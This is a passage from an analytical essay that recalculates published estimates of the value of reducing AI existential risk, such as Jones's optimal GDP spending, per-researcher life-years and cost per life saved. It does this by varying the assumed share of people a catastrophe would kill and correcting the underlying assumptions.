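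If the package instead lowered existential risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points and the average catastrophe killed 40% of people, the benefit to present Americans would fall to about $372 billion, less than the package might cost. But Shulman and Thornley chose 0.1 points as a cautious assumption and consider 0.5 more realistic. With 0.5 points, the benefit would be about $1.9 trillion, even at the 40% death toll.

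They also value the package in life-years. Unlike Lewis, they use projections of how many Americans there will be at each age and how long they can expect to live. At $100,000 per life-year, the cautious version is worth $412 billion, only slightly more than its maximum cost. It would fail the test if the share killed were below 54%.

### What halving the death toll does to Jones's result

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk from AI if they care only about their own lives. In his model, people give up some consumption for ten years to lower the risk of a catastrophe at the end of that period. If the catastrophe happens, everyone dies. Gilson (2026), explaining the result for Stanford's business school, also refers to "a disaster that could kill everyone."

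Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times what that person consumes in a year. If the catastrophe is ten years away, he lowers this to about $7.5 million, because he counts only the years people would have left when it happens, and a 40-year-old with 40 years left would then have 30. In his main case, the risk is 1%, and money could remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year.

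Jones finds this level by comparing the consumption people give up with the value of the lives they expect to save. His equation has no separate term for the share killed, f, but it is easy to add:

e^(αx) = α × φ × δ × f × β × V ÷ u′(c)

Here x is the share of income spent on safety, α measures how effective the spending is, φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove, and δ is the risk without spending. V is the value of remaining life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Dividing by u′(c), the value of a little extra consumption, converts the discounted value into money. Jones's version is the same as setting f to 1.

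Halving f therefore has the same effect as halving the risk or the value of life. Jones reports both cases, and in each, spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%. Killing 40% of people has the same effect as reducing the removable part of the risk from 50% to 20%, which he also reports. The last two rows of the table come from solving the equation for lower death tolls, assuming that survivors live as they otherwise would have.

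| Share killed | Best annual spending |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 5.9% |
| 25% | 0.6% |
| Below about 24% | Nothing |

In Jones's main case, spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would kill at least about 26% of people. Below 24%, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar saves too little expected life to make up for the lost consumption.

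However, Jones's low risk figure is consistent with a catastrophe that some people survive. He uses 1%, although he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. An earlier survey in the same series asked about extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment together. A 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity gives each person the same 1% chance of dying as Jones's main case, so it leads to the same spending.

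Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in about 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%. If the assumed death toll were lower, spending nothing would be best in more of them. Jones's claim in the published chapter that spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios therefore depends partly on the assumption that everyone dies.

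### Five million life-years per researcher

A forum post from 2026 gave a median estimate of 5 million life-years saved per AI safety researcher. Its author assumed that everyone had about 60 years left, allowing for medical progress, and that extinction would come in ten years. Today's people would then lose 415 billion life-years. Adding people born in the meantime brought the total to about 500 billion. The author gave safety research a 50% chance of achieving a 5% reduction in risk, and divided the result among 2,500 researchers:

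500 billion × 50% × 5% ÷ 2,500 = 5 million

The calculation leaves out the probability of catastrophe. It works if research lowers the risk by five percentage points, for instance from 10% to 5%. If the 5% is a relative reduction, the calculation in effect treats extinction as certain without the research. With a 10% risk, the result falls to 500,000 life-years per researcher. If the catastrophe kills 40% of people, it falls to 200,000, and leaving out people born after the estimate lowers it to about 166,000. The missing probability accounts for most of this thirtyfold drop from the original figure.

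The low estimate, 830 life-years per researcher, has an error in the opposite direction. It gives everyone exactly 40 years to live and places extinction 30 years in the future, so each person loses ten years, for a total of 83 billion life-years. In reality, many older people would have died by then, and today's children would still have decades left. UN projections imply that people alive today will have about 180 billion life-years left in 2055, more than twice as many. If extinction came 40 years from now, this method would show no loss.

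### Hazem's corrected risk figure

Hazem calculated that starting a career in AI safety would do as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. His default for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.75%, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25%, and that even its most optimistic forecaster had given more than 0.75%. Hazem added a correction in May 2026 but otherwise left the article unchanged. He now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other numbers in it are probably wrong.

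Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe first prevented sufficiently advanced AI from being built. Replacing 0.75% with this figure makes the risk 33 times as large, but the figure is for takeover rather than deaths. The 11 forecasters' answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The combined estimate of the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining the group was 14%.

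Hazem's calculator also counts about 90 billion people, most of them in future generations. A donor who counts only the 8 billion alive today has to divide the result by about 11. Because the 25% covers takeovers of every kind, Greenblatt's average toll of one half is a suitable share killed. If the value of the career changes in proportion to each input, the result is roughly:

$5.1 million × 33 × (8 ÷ 90) × 0.5 ≈ $7.5 million a year

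The smaller number of people counted and the lower death toll almost offset the much higher risk. The $7.5 million is no more reliable than the $5.1 million, because both depend on Hazem's guess about tractability.

### The range of $16 to $12,000 per life

People in online discussions have cited a paper that found AI safety work saves a present life for between $16 and $12,000. The range appears in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), which is mainly about foods that people could still produce after a disaster such as a nuclear winter. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, also by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, gives the same range. Both papers compare it with $900 to $7,000 for global health charities.

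The 2022 paper explicitly assumes that an existential catastrophe caused by AI would kill 9 billion people. But it defines such a catastrophe as one in which AI permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, and some people could survive that. By contrast, Denkenberger and colleagues allow for a partial loss of potential from nuclear war. The eight researchers who answered their survey expected a full-scale nuclear war to reduce humanity's long-term potential by 42% on average.

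Using average inputs for AI, the paper combines two ways of estimating the risk over the next 100 years to get about 5.4%, or 486 million expected deaths. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous AI systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of catastrophes. Because the earliest additions help most, and each new researcher eventually brings in others, hiring one person removes about 0.019% of the risk. That saves roughly 94,000 lives for a career cost of $6 million, or $64 per life. The published range extends much higher because every input is uncertain.

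If the average catastrophe killed half of humanity, the range would double to $32–$24,000 per life. An estimate that counts only people alive today also needs a smaller number than 9 billion. If the risk were the same every year for a century, an average of 48% of today's 8.2 billion people, or about 3.9 billion, would still be alive when the catastrophe came. With both corrections, the range becomes roughly $73–$55,000, and its upper part is far above the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

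The paper may also understate the cost because it includes only one salary for each new researcher, who leads to an average of 2.3 researchers in total. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make AI safety work look too cheap. Paying all 2.3 at the same rate would raise the cost per life by more than a halved death toll does.

The table compares the six estimates from the point of view of someone who counts only present lives.

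| Estimate | Stated figure | Hidden or doubtful assumption | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | $9,200 per life-year | Each death costs 32.5 years, and only extinction matters | Cost too high |
| Shulman and Thornley | About a 1% chance of death per American per decade | Every existential catastrophe from AI or pandemics kills at least 5 billion people, and smaller catastrophes are left out | Too high for AI and too low for pandemics, with little effect on the total |
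| Jones | At least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios | Everyone dies | Spending too high for a given risk, though his main risk figure is low |
| Forum post on safety researchers | 5 million life-years per researcher | Extinction is certain without the research, unless the 5% reduction is absolute | Too high, perhaps by a factor of 30 |
| Hazem | Equivalent to donating $5.1 million a year | A 0.75% risk, with 90 billion people at stake | Risk too low and number of people too high, which roughly cancel |
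| Denkenberger and colleagues | $16–$12,000 per life | Every existential catastrophe from AI kills 9 billion people | Cost too low, by a factor of about two to five |
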